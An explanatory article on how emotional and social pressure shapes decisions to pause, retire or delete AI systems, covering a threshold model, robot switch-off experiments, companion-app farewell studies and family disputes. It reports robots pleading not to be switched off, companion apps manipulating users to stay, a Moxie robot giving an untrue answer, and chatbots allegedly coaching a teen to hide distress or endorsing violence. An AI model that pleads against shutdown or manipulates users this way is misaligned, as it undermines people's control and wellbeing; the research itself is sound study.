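# Emotional and social pressure on decisions to switch AI systems off

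## What is a decision to switch an AI system off, and who makes it?

A switch-off decision is any choice to pause, restrict, retire, delete or not release an AI system, or to reverse such a choice. The decider is the person or body with the power to make that choice, such as a chatbot user, a parent, a software company or a government. Most deciders are watched by people who can reward or punish them for what they choose. Customers may love the system, relatives may want it out of the house, and investors may depend on the income from it. These pressures often affect the decision, though they don't change how dangerous or useful the system is.

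Most AI systems in public use do not run on a single machine that someone could unplug. An app on a phone sends the user's words to a data centre, where a company's computers run a model. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and one set of weights can serve millions of conversations. Closing the app ends one conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. If the company stops running the model, no one can use it, but the company still has the weights and can run them again. The model is permanently lost only when no copy of the weights remains.

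### What the phrase covers

| Act | What stops | Can the decider reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One conversation | Yes, by starting another |
| Pausing a service | All use, for a time | Yes |
| Removing a feature | One function or kind of behaviour | Yes, if the old version survives |
| Retiring a model but keeping its weights | The model's place in a product | Yes, at the cost of running it again |
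| Deleting a user's history | The system's record of that user | No, unless a copy survives |
| Deleting weights | The model itself | No, unless a copy survives |
| Declining to release | Public access, before it begins | Yes, at any time |
| Restoring a system | The earlier switch-off | Usually, by withdrawing it again |

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to pause two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control order, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from both models, and the company disabled them for every customer in order to comply. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and both models went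 back to their previous users, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The same models could return because a pause leaves the weights unchanged, but the weeks of work lost during the pause could not be recovered.

Removing a feature is sometimes a minor change, but users can react strongly even when the change looks small. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped an editing panel called canvas from its newer models and let paying users keep it for a while on older ones. Users reacted very differently to a feature removal at Replika, a companion AI, which is a chatbot or robot that people use for ongoing emotional company. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in 2023, users treated the change as the death of their companion, according to a case study discussed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still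 feels human* (Lai, 2026).

A company retires a model by withdrawing it from a product, and does so in stages. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page distinguishes "legacy" models, which get no more updates, from "deprecated" models, which still work but have a retirement date, and "retired" models, which no longer respond to requests. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for one older ChatGPT model and 90 days' notice for another.

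A retired model may still be running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to all paying subscribers of its chat site (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Outright deletion is rare at this stage, according to Caswell's *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026). Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

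Only the company can bring a stored model back, though, so a user without access to it is in about the same position as if it had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to programmers. Four days later, the company also withdrew programmers' access to the version that matched ChatGPT's own, as Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

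Governments have ordered companies to delete algorithms and models, mostly for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica required the deletion of any algorithm that came even partly from illegally collected Facebook data. Its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-app company, gave the firm ninety days to destroy models it had built with users' data. The remedy may be becoming less popular. In 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360.

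Declining to release is the easiest of these acts to reverse, since the company can change its mind at any time. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public because of its skill at finding software flaws, and sold a restricted version, Fable 5, instead. A release can be much harder to reverse. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, a step the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as irreversible. Hosting sites can remove the file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. Thousands of people may then have copies, and nobody can switch them all off because each person controls only their own.

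### Who decides, and who presses on them

A user can end a session, close an account and usually delete a history. Pressure on these decisions comes from friends, relatives and other users online, and from the user's own attachment, which is an emotional bond with a particular AI system that makes losing it distressing. Attachment differs from ordinary reliance on a tool, and each can occur without the other. Lai read 1,482 posts from users protesting the loss of one chatbot model and found signs of a relationship with it in about 27% of them, signs of practical dependence in about 13%, and both in 6%. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these shares describe a few hundred vocal users and not chatbot users in general.

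In a household, one person often decides about a system that another person uses. A parent takes away a child's chatbot, or a daughter unplugs the robot that her widowed father talks to. The pressure is hard to escape because the person deciding lives with the people who object. Sometimes a regulator leaves the choice to the family. When the FTC acted against Apitor, a maker of robot toys whose app let a third party collect children's locations, its proposed order required the firm to delete the data unless parents consented to its being kept, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Announces Wide-Ranging Enforcement Actions on Privacy, Consumer Protection, and Anticompetitive Practices*. Usually, however, families have no procedure to follow. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the people and bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, but Article 3 excludes anyone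 using one for personal, non-professional purposes.

Companies make this decision both as makers of AI and as businesses that use it. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets the human overseer decline to use the system, override its output, or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. An overseer who can halt the system still faces a manager who will ask why the line went down. Customers, staff, investors, business partners and officials all put pressure on companies, and they don't all want the same outcome. Wu records that while users were campaigning for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, a member of the company's technical staff wrote publicly, "I hope it dies soon".

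States can order or request a switch-off. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Its AI Office can open a dialogue first, and the provider can offer safety commitments that the Commission may accept instead. In the United States, the legal basis for intervening was weaker in June 2026. President Trump had recently signed an order that stopped short of letting the government block a model's release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026), and the administration used export controls instead.

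That case also shows that it can be hard to name a single decision-maker. The government barred only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off all users because it could not tell them apart by nationality. There was pressure both before and after the order. The Hindustan Times, citing a Wall Street Journal account, reports that technology leaders had taken security worries about Anthropic's models to senior officials. Among them was the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* describes how both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the government afterwards.

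People face pressure both to keep AI systems on and to switch them off, at every level from households to government ministries. Grief and loyalty can keep a system running, while fear and anger can force a shutdown even when the system was doing little harm.

### A threshold model

A little arithmetic helps to separate pressure from good reasons. What follows is an illustration with made-up numbers, in arbitrary units.

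Let p be the chance that leaving the system on causes harm, H the size of that harm, and V the value that everyone together loses if the decider switches it off. Leaving the system on then costs pH on average. (The AI Act's definition of risk has the same two ingredients, the probability of harm and its severity.) Switching it off costs V for certain. A neutral decider, who weighs everyone's gains and losses and nothing else, switches off when

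pH > V, or equivalently p > V/H.

A decider's switch-off threshold is the probability of harm at which they would switch the system off. For a neutral decider, this threshold is V/H, so with H = 100 and V = 2, it is 2%.

Now add S, the social cost: what a decider stands to lose through other people's reactions, apart from the good or harm the system itself does. Angry customers count, and so do a furious teenager, a lost election and a chilly week at the office. A decider under pressure switches off when

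pH > V + S, or p > (V + S)/H.

If S = 6, the threshold rises from 2% to 8%. Suppose the best estimate of p is 5%. The expected harm is 5, more than the 2 that people would lose from a switch-off, so a neutral decider switches the system off. A decider under pressure compares 5 with 8 and leaves it running, which leaves people as a whole worse off by 3 on average.

Outrage can also make switching off the popular choice. S is then negative, because the decider gains by doing it. With S = -1, the threshold falls to 1%. At p = 1.5%, the decider switches the system off even though the expected harm of 1.5 is less than the 2 that people lose when it is off.

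Distortion is a shift in a switch-off decision caused by social cost rather than by the interests or risks at stake. In the model it equals S/H, so the shift is six percentage points upward when S = 6 and one point downward when S = -1. If S falls below -2, the decider will switch off a system that has no chance of doing harm, and if S is 98 or more, the decider will not switch off even a system that is certain to do harm.

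Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. The textbook rule is to treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold, which equals the harm of needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of needed treatment. Switching off a harmless system loses 2. Switching off a harmful one prevents a loss of 100 but also loses 2, so its net benefit is 98. The doctor's formula gives 2/(2 + 98), which is again 2%. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

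A short pause while engineers investigate plays a similar role for AI. Users lose much less from a pause than from a retirement, so V is small and a neutral decider should be quick to use it. But the outcry need not shrink along with the loss, so social pressure can distort decisions most when the precaution takes the least from users. If V is 0.2 for a pause, the neutral threshold is 0.2%. If people are just as angry about a pause as about a retirement, S is still 6 and the threshold rises to 6.2%, which is 31 times the neutral one.

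All of this depends on counting users' real losses as part of V. A lonely man who loses the chatbot he talks to every evening has lost something, and so has a novelist whose way of working depended on one model. Neither loss is a bias in the person who decides. V is also larger when no other system can do the same job. Wu found that 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Someone who counts users' grief as S will end up calling every considerate decision distorted. One way to tell V from S is to ask which losses would remain if nobody ever learned who made the choice. Those belong in V, and the rest in S.

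A backlash, meaning organised or mass public objection, raises S by threatening the decider, but it may also teach the decider something about V. If a company believed V was 2 and learns from the protests that it was really 5, the threshold ought to move to 5%, and a decider who moves it there is responding to new information rather than giving in to pressure.

The model assumes that a neutral decider counts everyone's losses in full, but real companies may not. A company that considers only its own losses might act as though V were 0.5 and withdraw a useful system at a 0.5% chance of harm. Protest that added a social cost of 1.5 would raise that threshold to 2%, the same as the neutral decider's, even though the company was acting out of fear of its customers. S therefore measures distortion only when the decider has V right to begin with.

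## Why do people hesitate to switch off a machine that seems alive?

A person deciding whether to switch off a machine can feel pressure even when nobody else objects. If the machine talks, or moves as though it were paying attention, someone alone with it may be slow to switch it off. The usual explanation is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. Researchers have tested this explanation by asking people to switch off a robot and timing how long they take.

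### Robots that ask to stay on

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an early experiment with iCat, a 38-centimetre tabletop robot with a movable face. Each volunteer spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with the robot as a partner. The researchers varied how good the robot's suggestions were and how politely it made them. The agreeable version asked whether it might suggest something, and the disagreeable version insisted that it was its turn. Before playing, the volunteers read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

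When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot started to plead, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as the player turned it and sped it up again if the player turned it back. (The title and the dial refer to the film *2001*, in which an astronaut shuts down a computer as it sings more and more slowly.) Nobody urged the players on, and they were free to leave the robot running.

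All 38 players in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average with the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds with the stupid, disagreeable one. The mixed versions fell in between, at 15.3 seconds for clever but disagreeable and 17.7 for agreeable but stupid. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and times within the slowest group varied a lot, so the researchers asked for "great care" in reading the results. The times were also measured from the order until the dial reached "off", so they include listening to the plea and can't distinguish players who politely let the robot finish its sentence from those who were agonising over the decision.

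Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, fixed the timing problem by starting the timer after the robot had finished speaking, and added a comparison group whose robot did not object to being switched off. Their 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked with some participants and confided in them (it claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself), while with others it recorded the answer and moved on. Participants didn't know that an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's lines.

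A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected, saying "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike did not significantly affect the choice.

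The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had taken the choice they were offered. Two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one mentioned surprise.

Among people who switched off a robot that objected, those who had had a machine-like conversation with it waited 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had had a friendly one. The researchers had expected people to find it hardest to switch off a robot that had been friendly and then objected. When the robot stayed silent, both groups took about five seconds.

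Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the robot's plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. An emotional outburst fits a robot that has spent ten minutes joking and confiding, but people who have heard ten minutes of replies like "your answer has been recorded" need time to make sense of it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure surprise or mental effort. The published averages imply that the 14.4-second figure comes from only about 14 people, and their times varied so widely that a few very slow people could account for much of it. The averages also leave out the most reluctant participants, those who never pressed the button.

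Switching off was optional in Horstmann's experiment, but in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), 106 students in Hungary were told at the outset to turn Nao off once they had finished a task with it. For most of them, the task was to guide the robot across a board of picture tiles. As each student was about to turn it off, the robot said that it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five students (33%) did not turn it off. Students took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide. Őrsi's doctoral thesis, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, adds that even the quickest group took about eight seconds.

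Some students had worked as the robot's equal, some as its supervisor, and some had only talked to it. Their role did not significantly change how many left the robot on, but supervisors took less time than the others to refuse its request to stay on and more time to grant it.

The 33% figure probably overstates how many people refused the order. Őrsi and colleagues counted students as not switching off the robot if they said they didn't want to or didn't know what to do. The experimenter, behind a partition in the same room, then told the undecided students that they could safely turn the robot off and that it wouldn't be harmed. According to the paper's description of the procedure, the students turned it off either way. So some of the 35 students counted as not switching it off were asking for advice, and brief reassurance from a person seems to have been enough for them to do it.

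These results are hard to combine into one rate. If none of 38 people leaves a robot on, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, and if 13 of 43 do, it could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Those ranges don't overlap, so Bartneck's players and Horstmann's students probably behaved differently. But the experiments differed in the robot, the wording of the plea, the firmness of the instruction and the way the researchers counted, and no one has varied these one at a time.

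The evidence on who gives in is also mixed. In Horstmann's experiment, people who strongly disliked robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whatever it did or said. Őrsi and colleagues found no significant difference in negative attitudes between students who switched the machine off and those who didn't. A difference appeared only in a statistical model that they reached after trying several combinations of factors, a method whose results often fail to repeat. In that model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67.

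### A robot arm that collapses

A machine can have some of this effect without speaking. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm and then press its power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as in an ordinary shutdown, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off, a movement the researchers designed to look like falling asleep.

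When the researchers asked the students to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 who saw the ordinary shutdown used words such as "dying" or "lifeless". Of the 20 who saw the slow shutdown, three described it negatively, and the rest spoke of sleep or of the arm going back to its place.

However, the arm had nodded at the students when they sat down and followed their hands as they worked, gestures that the researchers had designed and tested to convey greeting and interest. An arm bolted to a factory floor might not get the same reaction. Oberlender and Erel also did not measure whether anyone hesitated or refused, so their experiment is about how people feel after a switch-off.

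That feeling could still affect the next decision, because a person who remembers the last shutdown as a death may put off another one. A slower shutdown would be a simple remedy, but it might also make people more reluctant to switch the machine off again. Students who saw the arm fold itself away rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive than students who saw it collapse, and seeming alive may be what makes people hesitate. Testing this would take an experiment in which people switch off the same machine several times.

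### Chatbots and the moment of goodbye

No published experiment appears to have asked people to shut down a chatbot that pleads to stay on. The closest evidence is about people ending a conversation, which is a much smaller act.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first checked that people do say goodbye to software, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets. The share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, so the app can reply before they go.

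The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two people read every reply and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Farewells that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
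| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of cases, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer if the user left. Others demanded an answer, tempted the user with a secret or reward, ignored what the user had said, or described physically holding the user back.

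Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did none of this, so a companion app can evidently work without it. The audit doesn't show how far the other companies intended the behaviour. Character.ai, for example, hosts millions of characters created by users, and a clingy reply may partly reflect how a user wrote the character.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built an AI companion named Jessie and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. The participants then had to send a farewell, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Jessie's reply to the farewell varied at random.

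| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving |
|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 15.9 seconds |
| A plea that it needed the user and existed only for them | 41.7 seconds |
| A complaint that the user was leaving already | 43.1 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 55.1 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 seconds |
| A promise of "one more thing" to say | 97.8 seconds |

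All five tactics worked better than a plain goodbye, though the plea worked least well. The participants' ratings of their own feelings help explain why. Curiosity accounted for part of the extra time people stayed after the chatbot promised one more thing. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages in all five groups, because people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers had thought this likely, because people seldom feel guilty towards someone they met 15 minutes ago.

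Many people were also polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more, and classed 42.8% of the participants as courteous. The figure was 54.2% after the plea. One person who had already made it clear they were leaving still told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Three-quarters repeated that they were going, so most of them were by then trying to leave without being rude.

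A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook was no stronger after fifteen minutes of acquaintance than after five. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the farewell exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The plea raised the average rating from 45.6 to 70.0 on a 100-point scale, while the curiosity hook barely changed it. A company acting in its own interest would therefore drop the plea and keep the hook, which holds users for longer and annoys them less.

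The delays in these experiments are short, but someone trying to give up a companion app may have to get past such a message every evening. The message also appears just after they have decided to stop.

### Why people hesitate

Psychologists often explain these results by the "media equation", the idea from a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass that people automatically apply social rules to computers and other media. For most of human history, anything that talked back was a person, and the habits this created persist when people deal with machines. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that people respond this way even when they know the system is not human. On this account, someone may hesitate to switch off Nao, even if they don't believe the robot feels anything, for much the same reason that they wouldn't walk away from a colleague mid-sentence.

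Other explanations do involve a belief. A person might think the robot is frightened and pity it, or take its plea as a real wish and think it wrong to override. People may also just be surprised that the machine has done something odd, and stop to work out what is going on.

If people hesitated only out of social habit, a more sociable robot should be harder to switch off. Bartneck's results fit this, but in Horstmann's study the chatty robot was no more likely to be left on, and after it objected, people switched it off sooner than the other version. Participants who had talked with the chatty robot liked it more, and this went with more stress afterwards, but liking it did not make them hesitate longer.

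Surprise is harder to rule out. Horstmann compared a robot that pleaded to stay on with one that stayed silent, so people may have hesitated because of what the robot asked or because they didn't expect it to speak. The study didn't include a robot that said something equally unexpected but irrelevant, such as a football score. If people hesitated just as long after that, the content of the plea would hardly matter. Őrsi's experiment can't separate these explanations either, because every student heard the plea.

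Őrsi and colleagues found that 51 of their 106 students mentioned surprise in interviews afterwards. Students who reported more tension over the robot's request were more likely to leave it on. However, the tension score included items such as "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off", and it is unsurprising that people who were unsure about switching the robot off were less likely to do it. The researchers say they can't tell whether the tense students obeyed the robot or just froze.

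The Jessie experiment comes closer to separating these explanations, because every participant got a reply and only its content varied. People stayed in the chat much longer when the reply made them curious than when it expressed need. Curiosity may also explain some of the hesitation in the robot studies, since a person whose robot has just spoken out of turn may want to hear what it says next. But closing a chat window does nothing to the chatbot, and Jessie never claimed that it would be switched off. Pity might well have a stronger effect if people believed that the machine was about to lose something.

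The best evidence that some people believe the robot's plea comes from Horstmann's participants, who wrote about fear and the robot's will. However, these were 14 people explaining a choice they had already made. Őrsi and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which a robot protested against a human's order to turn it off. People who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to turn it off than people who thought of the mind as a kind of computation. This suggests that beliefs about whether a machine could have a mind play some part in the decision, though Spatola did not report how many people in each group left the robot on.

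The number of seconds people hesitate is a poor measure of their reluctance to switch off a machine that seems alive. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) told people to hit a child-sized humanoid robot, stopped them once they stood up to do it, and asked what they had been thinking. In the 65 interviews, some people said they had seen the robot as a social being, but people had also worried about what it cost, doubted that the mallet was real, needed a moment to take in a strange instruction, or felt pressed by the experimenter's authority. Riddoch and Cross point out that Bartneck's group had no evidence at the time that hesitation reflected how alive a robot seemed, and that Bartneck later acknowledged this. Whether people finally leave a machine on is better evidence. The most solid result of this kind is Horstmann's, in which 13 of 43 people left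 a robot on when it pleaded to stay on, compared with 1 of 42 when it didn't. This establishes that a plea can change what people do, but the reason for the effect is still unknown.

### Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots

Laboratory volunteers have usually only just encountered the robot, whereas bomb-disposal teams work with the same machine for months and rely on it to keep them away from explosives. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams for her 2013 doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*. Some had named their robots, and some described anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect how they used the machines.

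There is reason to believe the operators, because a team that holds its robot back has to send a person instead. But their answer is also what a professional would want to tell an interviewer. Interviews can show that operators are attached to a robot and still willing to risk it, but they can't show whether an operator ever waited too long to do so.

Concern for a machine can also lead people to stop it. Joel Garreau's *Washington Post* article *Bots on the Ground* (2007) tells a well-known story about a test in Arizona of a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect. The robot cleared mines by stepping on them, and lost a leg each time. Its inventor, Mark Tilden, thought the test was going well. But when the robot was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge ordered a halt because he found the test inhumane.

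The article reports this single incident from Tilden's side. If it happened as described, an officer stopped a robot out of sympathy while it was doing its job, in a minefield test where no human was in danger. Compassion for a machine can therefore lead people to stop it or to keep it running, depending on which seems to spare it from harm.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

In all of these laboratory studies, leaving the robot on had no downside for the participant and put nobody at risk, so the expected harm pH in the threshold model was about zero. Participants had little reason to switch the robot off beyond habit or an instruction, so even slight discomfort could decide the matter. The fact that a third of people spared a harmless robot is therefore very weak evidence of how many would spare a dangerous one. The experiments show the direction of a plea's effect on people's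 decisions but not its strength.

Some evidence suggests that this reluctance persists even when human lives are at stake. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* cites research in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they attributed feelings to it. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* discusses similar findings. However, the participants were saying what ought to be done in hypothetical moral dilemmas. In a real emergency, people might act faster than their answers suggest, or they might freeze, as some of Őrsi's students perhaps did.

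A half-minute delay matters little to a company planning a model's retirement, but it is a long time for a factory worker whose colleague is caught in a machine. Designers of emergency stops could reasonably conclude that a machine should not be able to talk while someone is reaching for the button.

The participants were also mostly young, and many were students at technical universities. They knew the robot for about ten minutes and switched it off once. A person who shuts down a household robot every night may stop noticing its protests within a week, or may grow more attached to it, as seems to have happened with users who grieved when a company withdrew their chatbot. Horstmann and colleagues call for long-term studies to settle this.

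Most people did switch the robot off, including 30 of the 43 whose robot told them it was scared. Encouragement from a human authority makes it easier to act despite sympathy for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck's group that copied Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, with a robot in place of the person who appeared to receive electric shocks. With an experimenter urging them on, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, even though they were uncomfortable and felt compassion for the robot. In the matching experiment with a human victim, 40% did. An engineer with a clear order from a manager is in a similar position to the participants, but someone alone at home with a companion app has nobody to tell them that it is all right to turn it off.

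## How do families press for or against switching a system off?

Relatives with strong views about a system may influence a user's decision whether to switch it off. At home, a child may beg to keep a robot, or a parent may take a chatbot away. Families also put pressure on companies, usually after a child has been hurt or has died. An engineer or executive might also listen to a husband or daughter before making a decision at work. The evidence is strongest for pressure on companies, because it is recorded in court filings and can be dated. Evidence from households consists mostly of personal accounts, and there is little evidence about the influence of engineers' and executives' own relatives.

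### The end of a children's robot

Moxie was a 15-inch talking robot with an animated face. The Californian company Embodied made it for children aged five to ten, especially autistic children, and sold it for $799, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*. The robot relied on a language model in a data centre, so it could hold a conversation only as long as Embodied paid for the computing.

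In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and that every Moxie robot would probably stop working within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that the lead investor in a planned funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. Parents lost money and also had to explain to a young child why the robot would stop talking. Some filmed the moment, and videos of crying children spread on social media.

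Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes an owner who asked her Moxie whether she should keep it on a shelf after the company turned it off. It said yes, because then they could keep chatting. This was untrue, and a parent whose child heard the same answer would have had to correct it.

Some owners demanded refunds, which Embodied gave only to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, according to Latin Times (2024). To save the service, parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees or asked the company to publish Moxie's software so that others could run it, and some reportedly suggested buying the firm. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, acknowledged these ideas in a public post and apologised. The company said it was looking for ways to keep the robots going, perhaps under another owner, but couldn't promise anything.

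The families' pressure could have little effect, because Embodied had run out of money and could not have kept the service running just to please them. But their offers to pay higher fees are some evidence of V, the value that people lose when a system is switched off. An offer to pay is stronger evidence than an angry post, though making an offer is still easier than paying. Nobody appears to have counted the offers, and the videos can't show how many children grieved or for how long.

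Designers could make such endings easier for parents. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) discuss the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s, in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset the children looking after them, but some that had been raised well found a partner and moved away. Knox and colleagues suggest that a similar happy departure might reduce distress when a person stops using a companion.

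### Simulations of the dead

A deadbot is a program that imitates a dead person, usually built from messages and recordings the person left behind. Relatives can disagree about whether to end one, and each may have a reasonable claim. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska examine the problem through three invented scenarios in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024).

In one of them, an elderly parent secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a deadbot to comfort the family. After the parent's death, one adult child wants nothing to do with it but still receives a stream of messages in the parent's voice. Another talks to it, finds this exhausting, and feels guilty about what will happen to it. Neither child can suspend the service, because that would break the contract their parent signed.

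In another scenario, a dying mother leaves a deadbot for her eight-year-old son. It helps him at first, but then its replies start to suggest that he will soon meet her in person. A relative who stopped it at that point would have a good reason, but would also end the boy's conversations with his mother. In the remaining scenario, a simulation of a grandmother starts inserting advertisements into its conversations with her grandchild. The grandchild wants to turn it off respectfully, but the company has no procedure for that.

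Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies create such procedures, which might include a digital funeral. They would also limit deadbots to adults and require consent from both the person whose data is used and the people meant to talk to the deadbot. The consent rule would have prevented most of the trouble in the first scenario, since neither child had agreed to anything.

A household like that one has no single V, because what comforts one sibling distresses the other. The service could settle part of the dispute by letting each relative stop receiving messages without deleting the deadbot. But that won't satisfy a relative who thinks the imitation insults the dead.

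The scenarios are fictional, so they can't show how often families fall out over a deadbot. There are real cases of a related problem, in which a stranger makes the imitation. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* that journalists found user-made bots on Character.ai imitating two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell. Removing such a bot should be a much easier decision for a company, because the family may suffer for as long as it is up and the stranger who made it loses little if it goes.

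### Taking a companion away from a teenager

Parents have more power over a teenager's chatbot than over a dead relative's contract, but less than they might expect. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. The controls require a voluntary link between accounts, according to a lawsuit by the state of Florida described in Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, so a teenager who objects could presumably refuse. Nolan reports that Meta promised controls that would let parents block its AI characters and see summaries of what their children discussed with the characters. China's rules go further by requiring guardians' consent.

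A ban at home may also fail to cover every device. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl, named only as Emma in the court papers, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports their claim that she used it on a school-issued laptop and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. They also allege that she asked the chatbot how to stop, and that it coached her to hide her distress from her family, which would have kept her parents from intervening. Google responded that it had built crisis-hotline information into its AI search features.

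Chatbots can also make a family argument worse. In a lawsuit against Character.ai, two Texas families alleged that a chatbot told a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. If this is true, the system the parents wanted to restrict was encouraging their son to resist them violently. But a single exchange doesn't show how often this happens.

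*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) provides broader evidence from an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts. A language model had selected posts that appeared to be written by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had the label.

Users said their companions comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations, but also disrupted their schoolwork and were hard to stop using. Many knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilt, obligation, or grief. A parent who says "it's only a program" is therefore probably telling the teenager something they already know.

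An earlier study by Namvarpour's group, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), dealt more directly with relapse. It examined 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17 and found repeated cycles of quitting and coming back. Some teenagers stopped, often after thinking about the harm, seeing people in person again, or getting fed up with the app's restrictions.

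Parents can't tell from these studies how likely a relapse is. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so teenagers who gave up a chatbot easily would rarely appear. Still, the posts suggest that a ban alone may not last, since the teenagers who stopped had often found their own reason to quit or other company.

### Bereaved parents and the companies

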